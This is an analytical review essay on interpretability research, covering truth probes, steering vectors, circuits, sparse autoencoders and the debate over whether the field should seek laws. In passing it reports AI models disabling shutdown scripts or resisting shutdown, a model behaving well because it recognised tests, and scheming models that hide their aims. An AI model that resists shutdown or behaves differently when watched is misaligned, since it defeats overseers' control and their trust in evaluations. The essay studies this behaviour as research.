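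They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one it gives for true statements, where 0 means no change and 1 means complete success. For probes trained on cities in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from the averages scored 0.77. The direction from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, scored 0.13, although the two probes classified about equally well. But a direction from the averages of likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though it was a poor guide to truth. The true statements about Spanish words are nearly always the probable ones, so this test cannot separate the effect of truth from that of probability.

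### What "not" does to a truth probe

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two earlier kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30B and found that they failed "in very basic ways". One of them, a non-linear probe by Azaria and Mitchell, worked on statements like those in its training data but not on the same statements with "not" added. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. Marks and Tegmark concede part of this argument, since their simple statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

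Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, explained the failure on negations with a second direction. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from its average, the activation is then roughly

$$h=\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in every sentence, whereas the contribution of $t_P$ changes sign when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained by averaging on ordinary statements points along $t_G+t_P$. For a negated statement, its score is

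$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot\tau(t_G-t_P)=\tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

The probe works on negations if $t_G$ is the longer vector. If the two are equally long, it gives no information, and if $t_P$ is longer, it labels true negated statements false and vice versa. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and identified more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

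Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. As the formula implies, probes trained on ordinary statements about cities almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, the only layer Bürger and colleagues had examined, each direction accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, $t_G$ accounted for more of the variation than $t_P$, and the probes worked on negated statements.

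Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. But the equation is more general than their conclusion suggests, because it fits all three stages if only the lengths of the two vectors change. It also fits Marks and Tegmark's earlier observation that in LLaMA 2 13B, the directions for ordinary and negated statements start out opposite, become perpendicular, and finally align. The equation gives the same sequence, since the inner product of $t_G+t_P$ and $t_G-t_P$ goes from negative through zero to positive as $t_G$ grows.

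The second direction was a discovery because it explains behaviour in layers and models that weren't used to find it. Adding negated statements to the training data is closer to refitting, since it fixes the probe's errors on those statements but doesn't predict where the probe will fail next. Still, adding statements of one kind can improve a probe on others. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to training data made up of "larger than" ones, their probes improved on average across datasets with quite different sentences.

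### Counting, spelling and sycophancy

Recent studies mostly report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Poulis and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, and Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

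| Model | Training data | Score on similar data | New data | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layers 4–10 | Facts about cities | Close to 1 | The same facts with "not" | About 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | Counting in a list of two cities | Close to 1 | Counting in a list of five cities | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Any of five kinds of true and false statement | Over 0.95 | Sycophantic answers | About 0.55 |
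| Llama 3.3 70B | Statements made under an instruction to be dishonest | Over 0.95 | The five kinds of statement | As low as 0.28 |

The counting statements have the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. With only two cities, the model can check each fact separately instead of counting. It has to count when there are five, and probes trained on the shorter lists fail on these statements. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about their truth, but along a different direction. Results for sums were mixed. A probe trained on sums with one operation scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities, even though the material is so different, but a probe trained on sums with two operations scored under 0.65 on sums with three.

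The model, rather than the probe, may be responsible for some of these failures. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether Llama could solve the harder sums, and if it could not, it had no truth value to represent. The harder statements are also longer. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), concludes that truth probes generalise well and can help filter out unreliable answers. According to Poulis and colleagues, its probes transferred strongly between simple logical variants of a statement but less strongly to difficult question sets.

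The direction a probe finds also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Adding the question also made probes trained on sums do better on facts about cities. Anyone who claims to have found a model's truth direction therefore needs to specify the prompt as well as the layer.

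All these tests keep a probe fixed and change the statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes for each change, which tests the representation itself. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. On the original simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Scores fell as the model assigned lower probability to the wording, and translation lowered them even when the wording stayed probable.

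Negation barely affected the retrained non-linear probe, so the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probe rather than the activations, which still separated true from false. Retraining did not repair the decline with typos, however. That decline was about as steep for questions that the model normally answered correctly, so ignorance of the facts does not explain it. Some of the changes are artificial, and enough typos would make a statement hard for anyone to judge, but dependence on familiar spelling is still a limit that the truth direction's discoverers did not state.

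Ying and colleagues tested probes on lies rather than just false statements. They asked a model science questions, then repeated each question with a message from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics mostly failed to detect it. But some switches may not have been lies, since a model might treat a claimed PhD as evidence, so a probe that classifies such an answer as honest isn't clearly wrong.

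Chat training seems to contribute to the failure. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70B model before chat training and 0.62 after it. The two versions differ only in that last stage of training, so this comparison isolates a single cause better than most comparisons between models.

### Two ways to repair a probe

A probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophancy, did well on each. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes had missed it. But a joint probe can succeed without any general feature. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) for facts and along (0, 1) for sycophantic answers. A probe along (1, 1) then classifies both correctly, although it doesn't correspond to any feature the two domains share.

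Ying and colleagues consider the possibility that their general probe may combine several separate features, because of how their directions steered a smaller Llama model. On factual questions, directions specific to one domain slightly widened the gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Training a probe on several kinds of lie together counts only as refitting until the probe detects a kind it wasn't trained on, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade even broadly trained detectors.

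They also report a relation so precise that it looks like a law. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the directions of probes trained in two domains, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations in domain B, which records how their entries vary together. The quantity

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one domain worked in another. The ordinary cosine between the two directions accounted for 56%.

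This formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the activations from domain B. Probe B is almost always right on those activations, so any probe whose scores closely follow its scores must be too. Most of the relation therefore follows from mathematics, and Ying and colleagues found it just as reliably in simulated data. The formula improves on the ordinary cosine, which gives equal weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. But a researcher needs labelled examples from the new domain to train probe B and could use them to measure the transfer directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining a success or failure than for predicting one.

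### When steering works

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from pairs of texts. For a behaviour such as agreeing with the user, they record the model's activations for an answer that shows the behaviour and for one that doesn't, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences over many pairs.

In 2024, Tan and others found that steering vectors work on average for many behaviours but very unevenly, so an average effect can hide cases where steering fails or works poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) summarises their results. On some inputs the vector has almost no effect or pushes the model the wrong way, some behaviours hardly respond to steering at all, and a vector often works less well when the prompt differs from those used to make it.

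Braun looked for signs in the training activations that a vector would be unreliable. The first is disagreement among the differences that go into the average. Here are two invented behaviours with two pairs each:

| | First difference | Second difference | Average | Cosine of each difference with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (1, 0.2) | (1, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.98 |
| Behaviour B | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 0.45 |

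Behaviours A and B yield the same steering vector, but it describes every pair for A well and neither pair for B. Across 36 sets of questions about a chat assistant's behaviour and personality, Braun found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat tended to be more reliable when the pairs agreed more. Steering also tended to be more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer lay further apart along the vector, relative to their spread.

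This relation is a better candidate for a regularity than any single steering vector. Researchers can calculate both measures from the model's activations before steering, whereas the outcome is measured in its output, so the relation isn't true by definition. It also gives a reason to expect steering to work poorly for some behaviours, so those failures can be stated as a limit. But it has been tested on only one model, with one way of making vectors and mostly one style of question. Tests on other models would show whether the same level of agreement is enough for steering to work in each.

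Braun attributes unreliability to behaviours that the model represents non-linearly, which no single vector can fit. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because the differences could also disagree if the pairs are poorly matched, for example if the answers differ in length or topic as well as in behaviour. Better-matched pairs would raise the agreement in that case, but it would stay low if the representation were non-linear.

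Braun also made steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall. So a successful steering vector is one of several that would have worked, which is another reason not to treat it as the model's own direction for the behaviour.

### A circuit on altered prompts

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts in a single format. For example, Wang and others studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behavior to a set of attention heads, which they described as carrying out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains.

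Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added the words "Mary was happy" in the middle, so that both names appear twice. The algorithm now has no name left to output. In a further version, Mary appears three times. They compared the full model with the circuit alone, using the difference between the log-probabilities of "Mary" and "John":

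| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John", so the model still gives the right answer to a prompt that the algorithm cannot handle. The circuit does even better than the model. This counts against it as an explanation of the model, because the ratio of a faithful circuit's performance to the model's would be close to 1.

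The high score was a side effect of the test. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with average values. The heads that detect repeated names then have access to only one name, the second "John". They always mark John as the repeated name, later heads suppress it, and the circuit predicts "Mary". In the full model, some of these heads also respond to the second "Mary", so their attention is split. The original prompts could not reveal this difference, because only John appears twice in them.

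Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits again using the altered prompts. The new circuits contained every head in the original circuit. Their connections overlapped with the original's by 92% when Mary appeared twice and 85% when she appeared three times. The extra connections came from the additional words. Most heads kept their earlier functions.

The parts of the mechanism therefore carried over to new prompts much better than the description of what they do together. This supports treating circuits as objects, though only within one small model and for prompts much like the original. It is also evidence against inferring a general algorithm from a circuit's success on a single prompt format.

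### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

If SAE latents match the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to detect and control those concepts. Three studies from 2025 tested this by comparing SAE-based methods with methods that don't need an SAE.

Kantamneni and others trained probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They chose conditions in which a short list of meaningful latents should help most, such as few training examples, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on some datasets. But adding them to a collection of ordinary probes, from which the researchers picked the most promising one for each dataset, did not consistently improve the results.

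A team at Google DeepMind tested ways to detect harmful requests, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards that were unlike the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and new kinds of request. A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the SAE on chat data closed roughly half the gap. Because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

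*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a method could not score well by inserting the concept into nonsense. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, scored about 0.6, and steering with SAE latents scored under 0.2.

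### Choosing better latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in 2025 that such comparisons often use the wrong latents. A latent can be active whenever a text mentions baseball without making the model write about baseball. They scored latents by their effect on the output, removed those with low scores, and reported that steering improved two- to threefold. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) likewise argues that learning to reconstruct activations does not guarantee latents useful for steering.

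Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed how latents are labeled. They searched Gemma 2 9B for latents that were active on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange with a given topic tag, such as "baseball", which users had assigned to their own questions. Steering with the 50 best matches from each forum came close to AxBench's result for LoRA on several forums but still fell short of prompting. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' output score made only a modest difference, so latents that matched a topic well usually influenced the output too.

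The comparison with AxBench is imperfect, partly because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their SAE handled best, whereas a user with a particular concept in mind has to use whatever latent is available. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, while AxBench used one for all. Prompting scored higher with their labels than in AxBench, which suggests that the concepts were also easier. Randomly chosen latents with the usual automatic labels did about as badly as AxBench had reported, which supports their explanation. The method also worked at a layer and on forums that they had not used to develop it.

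A third way to improve steering is to combine several similar latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) does this and gets better results. This makes sense if SAEs often split one concept among several latents, as Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents suggest. Such splitting would also mean that a single latent is not the right unit for that concept.

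### A weaker tool can still be right

Losing to a baseline does not show that an SAE's latents are artefacts. The linear probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of the concept they had to detect. Prompting beats every kind of steering in AxBench, but that ranking measures control over the model's output, and a successful prompt does not show how the model represents a concept. A clear label does not show that a latent reflects something the network learned either, since Heap and colleagues showed that latents from untrained networks can also have clear labels.

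Some of the negative results count against particular latents. If a latent matched the model's own feature for harmful intent, it should activate on harmful requests even in unfamiliar forms. DeepMind's 20 latents fitted the familiar requests but did worse on unfamiliar ones, so as a group they probably tracked topics and phrases that happened to go with harm in the training data. The linear probe shows that the activations at the same layer contained something more general, which the SAE had missed. This makes the result a stronger objection than a low steering score.

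Peng, Movva and others argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. (Three of them later proposed the theory of atomic features.) To detect harmful requests, a researcher can label examples and train a probe. But a researcher who wants to find out what distinguishes two collections of text doesn't yet know which concepts to label, and an SAE can provide thousands of candidate concepts. On this view, the three benchmarks tested SAEs on tasks where SAEs had no advantage.

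The argument explains the pattern of results well, but it lowers the standard that a latent has to meet. Suggestions are useful even if only one in ten turns out to be right, but a law would have to be right far more often. A researcher can, however, test a concept suggested by an SAE by labeling new texts for it, training an ordinary probe, and checking whether the probe still works when the texts contain negation or misspellings or cover a different topic.

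## Whether interpretability should seek laws

By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had made SAE research a lower priority had also dropped its older goal of reverse-engineering whole networks, though researchers elsewhere still defended that goal. They disagree about how thoroughly to understand a network, which is not quite the same as whether to look for laws. Someone could work out every circuit in one model without learning anything about the next, and a law could hold for thousands of models that nobody understands in detail. But both sides have to assume that some findings will carry over to new models, which requires laws or something close to them.

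### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao points out that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. An honest model and one that is scheming (hiding its real aims from its developers) might answer every test question alike. Gao compares behavioural tests to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can show all at once that several assumptions were wrong.

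Gao also expects future AI to look very different from today's models. Developers can judge whether a safety method will keep working if they know why it works, but not if they only found it by trial and error. A complete account of one model is not enough for this, because it may not apply to another kind of model. Gao hopes that rigorous work on small models will reveal "recurring motifs", and that researchers would learn from an interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

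Gao has no precise definition of full understanding but suggests two ways to measure progress. To test a feature's label, a researcher uses the label alone to predict how active the feature should be on each token, then runs the model with these predictions in place of the real activations. If a feature labelled "month" is also slightly active on "semester", and the model relies on this, the substitution will make the model worse, which shows that the label is incomplete. To test a circuit, researchers can use causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap makes no difference. If a circuit is supposed to track only whether a subject is plural, an activation from a sentence about dogs should work just as well in one about cats. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics the field has devised.

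The best sign of progress is that circuits have become smaller. The circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao and others have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this in new models they trained to be easier to interpret, and most of the neurons outside those circuits are still much harder to understand.

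The two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared show that networks with the same output can be organised very differently, so regularities found in models trained for interpretability may hold only for such models. Finding the same small circuits in ordinary models would greatly strengthen Gao's case, and a score still at zero on the strictest metrics after years of work would weaken it. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and presents pursuing it as a bet with a very large payoff.

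### The case for working on concrete tasks

Neel Nanda's team set out the opposing view in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability research, including its own, and found that most techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. It recommends choosing a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then a "proxy task" that measures progress towards that goal on current models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

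The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well because it noticed them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need a general law, because their question was about one model. The DeepMind team notes that such a vector could contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could cause misbehaviour rather than reveal it, but doubts that this happened.

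Proxy tasks can also test understanding. One of the team's examples is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. This is a small version of the test Goodman's account suggests, which is to predict unexamined cases. The pragmatic approach therefore does not rule out general findings, but it gives researchers no particular reason to check whether a successful prediction holds for other models.

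A task can also stop measuring what researchers care about. DeepMind's team imagines a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such lies and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post, supports the pragmatic approach but considers this its main risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that researchers will pursue better scores at the expense of understanding.

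Nanda's team would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if it verifiably worked on such tasks, and does not rule out that time and investment could produce one. The team also grants that foundational science makes more sense for people who expect dangerous AI to be very different from language models. It expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current ones, whereas Gao expects large differences, so much of their disagreement about research comes from different forecasts about AI.

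### Trust beyond the tested cases

Another of DeepMind's examples shows how far a local success can be trusted. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished solving maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

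The prediction was right for Gemini, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the same clarification. DeepMind's team had no access to those models' internals, so it could only speculate about the reason. This supports Gao's warning about fixes that work for unknown reasons. But a complete map of Gemini's circuits would not have let researchers predict Codex's behaviour either. For that, they would have needed a generalisation about which models treat shutdown as another problem to solve.

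In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough for "robust guarantees". A commenter on Gao's post argues that to be certain of the answer to even one question about a network, a researcher has to understand the whole network, because hidden structure anywhere in it could change the answer. Without certainty, ambitious research can still offer better-supported judgements, but then it differs from pragmatic research only in degree. The commenter adds that even good judgements are hard to reach when networks compensate for the parts that experimenters remove.

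Laws could make some judgements easier, because researchers can check a law's conditions without inspecting the whole network. Braun's warning signs for unreliable steering vectors are a little like such conditions, and more precise signs that held across models would be useful to both camps.

Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find a valid explanation for each region of the data but none for all of it. The explanations would then be like the maps in an atlas, which together cover the Earth although no single flat map is accurate everywhere. If networks are like this, interpretability would produce many conditional generalisations but no overall law, and trusting a model on a new input would also require knowing which explanation applies to it. The circuit for John and Mary is a milder case, because its parts carried over to altered prompts but the description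 of its algorithm did not.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues instead look for laws in how training produces networks. They want a theory that starts from first principles, makes numerical predictions and has stated limits on where it applies. They call it "learning mechanics" because training moves a network's weights through a space of possible values much as forces move an object.

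Proponents argue that such a theory is possible because so little about training is hidden. Researchers know the architecture, the objective and the rule for updating the weights, and can record every weight and activation at every step. A network's designers write down its equations of motion, whereas physicists had to infer theirs. A theory is still difficult to develop because the equations interact in complicated ways with complicated data.

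One success concerns the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. With the standard setup, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so a value chosen on a small network is wrong for a large one. Theorists asked how the rate must change with width for training to stay well behaved as the width grows without limit. They write it as

$$\eta=\eta_0\cdot\text{width}^{\,c}$$

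where the theory determines $c$ and developers find $\eta_0$ by experiment. Suppose $c=-1$ and the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.008. At a width of 4,096, which is 16 times as large, the formula gives 0.0005. When developers scale the rate and the starting weights in the right way, the best $\eta_0$ stays almost constant, so they can tune it cheaply on a small network. This predicts something about networks that nobody has trained yet, although it concerns training and not representations. The theory also describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

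Simon and colleagues are also encouraged by similarities between networks. For example, image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Behaviour that many systems share should depend mostly on what they have in common, so it should have a simpler description than any one of the systems. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how widely representations converge.

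Sceptics object that researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the phenomena appeared only with recent large models, that researchers can now get quick answers from experiments, and that other major sciences also took decades to develop. Some people think that theory is limited to networks far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one part, such as the learning rate, can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. They also doubt that AI will work out the theory on its own before people do, and expect people working with AI to make the breakthroughs.

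Given these replies, the lack of a theory so far is weak evidence that none is possible. But the replies are not evidence that a theory will cover representations of particular concepts, and Simon and colleagues are cautious about explaining meaning with a theory. They call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and think this is natural, because nobody can write down a formula for distinguishing dogs from cats by their pixels. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Biologists explain organisms partly by how they evolved, and Simon and colleagues expect the mechanisms in networks to make most sense in light of how training formed them. The two fields divided the work in this way on the circle of months, which interpretability researchers found and theorists later derived from word counts.

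Simon and colleagues also list problems they expect a theory to solve within a decade. These include defining mathematically the features that networks learn and establishing which kinds of networks learn similar representations. They call predicting scaling-law exponents a decisive test. The theory would have to calculate how fast a model's loss falls with size from the data, architecture and training method, before anyone measures it. Liu and colleagues came close to this for width alone, but an older theory predicts the same exponent. If theorists still could not calculate exponents after another decade, the programme would look much less promising.

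### Exceptions and coarse laws

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that networks are hard to explain briefly because they are complex systems, with countless weak interactions between their parts. The weights of an advanced model take up about a terabyte, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, they reason, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Short explanations also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

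The argument about size counts against explaining a model completely, but a law does not have to explain everything. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, yet one short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature without specifying where any molecule is. Simon and colleagues make the same point about maps, which are useful because they leave things out. Hendrycks and Hiscott would largely agree, since they note that meteorologists do not track individual molecules and quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to look for "generalizable rules" at a higher level.

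Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. A rule that correctly predicts a model's behaviour for 99.9% of requests is still wrong for 1,000 out of a million. An attacker will look for exactly those exceptions, and a coarse law may not help with them even if it is true.

A law helps more if its conditions are explicit. Researchers can tell from word counts alone that "May" breaks the symmetry behind the circle of months, so they can expect it to be out of place before they look inside a network. They can't predict an exception this way if it breaks no stated condition. For example, they learned only by experiment that typos weaken truth probes, because no theory of those probes had implied it.

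Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, for instance to make a model more honest. This avoids the laborious tracing of circuits but still relies on generalisation. A developer who steers a model towards honesty must assume that the pattern being changed still tracks honesty in untested situations. Truth probes have often failed in such situations, so exceptions are as serious a problem for this approach as for circuits.

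The other half of their case is that the field has produced almost no useful results. They mention saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network. A 2020 study found that these maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, but the components the team found did worse when the format changed slightly.

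Christopher Potts replies in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field has already led to many improvements. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find an image classifier that outperformed its rivals. Such improvements show that "almost no returns" is an exaggeration, but they do not answer the argument about exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field's record to decide its funding, so the evidence most likely to persuade them would be an account of a large model's mechanism that held up in new formats and improved safety more than simpler methods did.

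### Mechanisms and the missing paradigm

Another of Potts's examples suggests that a mechanism can serve the same purpose as a law if it applies beyond the models in which it was first found. The discovery of induction heads, which transformers use to copy earlier text, led to improvements in state-space models, a different architecture. Induction heads also recur in transformers of many sizes, so researchers have good reason to expect them in a new transformer, which they would not have for a circuit found only once.

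The field may first need better concepts for describing mechanisms. People often call interpretability pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not settled on a paradigm, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's term for the concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues instead that the field adopted the paradigm of computational neuroscience. Neuroscientists already described representations as spread across many neurons, and they cooled parts of the brain to see what would stop working, much as interpretability researchers ablate components. Sharkey grants that this view is subjective, and that the field could still count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning.

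In Kuhn's account, results that a paradigm cannot explain accumulate until they cause a crisis. Sharkey thinks research on SAEs reached this stage in 2025. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, latents split as dictionaries grow, and the paradigm does not explain why features have the geometry they do.

Sharkey's proposed remedy is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not affect the answer to a question about chess. An SAE can keep adding latents indefinitely, but this method can divide a network only so finely, because the parts must add up to the original weights. Sharkey defines a feature as whatever property of the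 input activates a given mechanism. On this view, laws about representations would follow from laws about mechanisms. Sharkey admits that the method was not yet robust or scalable enough to show that it solves these problems in practice.

For laws, it is more useful to ask whether a field has the wrong concepts or has had too little time than whether it has a poor paradigm or none, a distinction that a commenter on Sharkey's post questions. Laws that use "feature" and "direction" will keep failing if those are the wrong concepts, no matter how many networks researchers test. If the field is only young, the same concepts should gradually explain more of the puzzling results. Two theories from 2026 favour the second possibility. Karkada and colleagues explained the geometry of months and years, and Peng and colleagues offered an account of splitting, both keeping the idea that networks represent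 things along directions.

The first of these theories also competes with Sharkey's explanation of geometry, that features lie where they do because of the mechanisms that later act on them. Months form a circle even in word embeddings, which have no later layers, so later mechanisms cannot be the whole explanation. But they could still reshape the circle in a transformer. Researchers could test this by training a transformer on a task that requires a different arrangement from the one word counts predict, and seeing which it learns.
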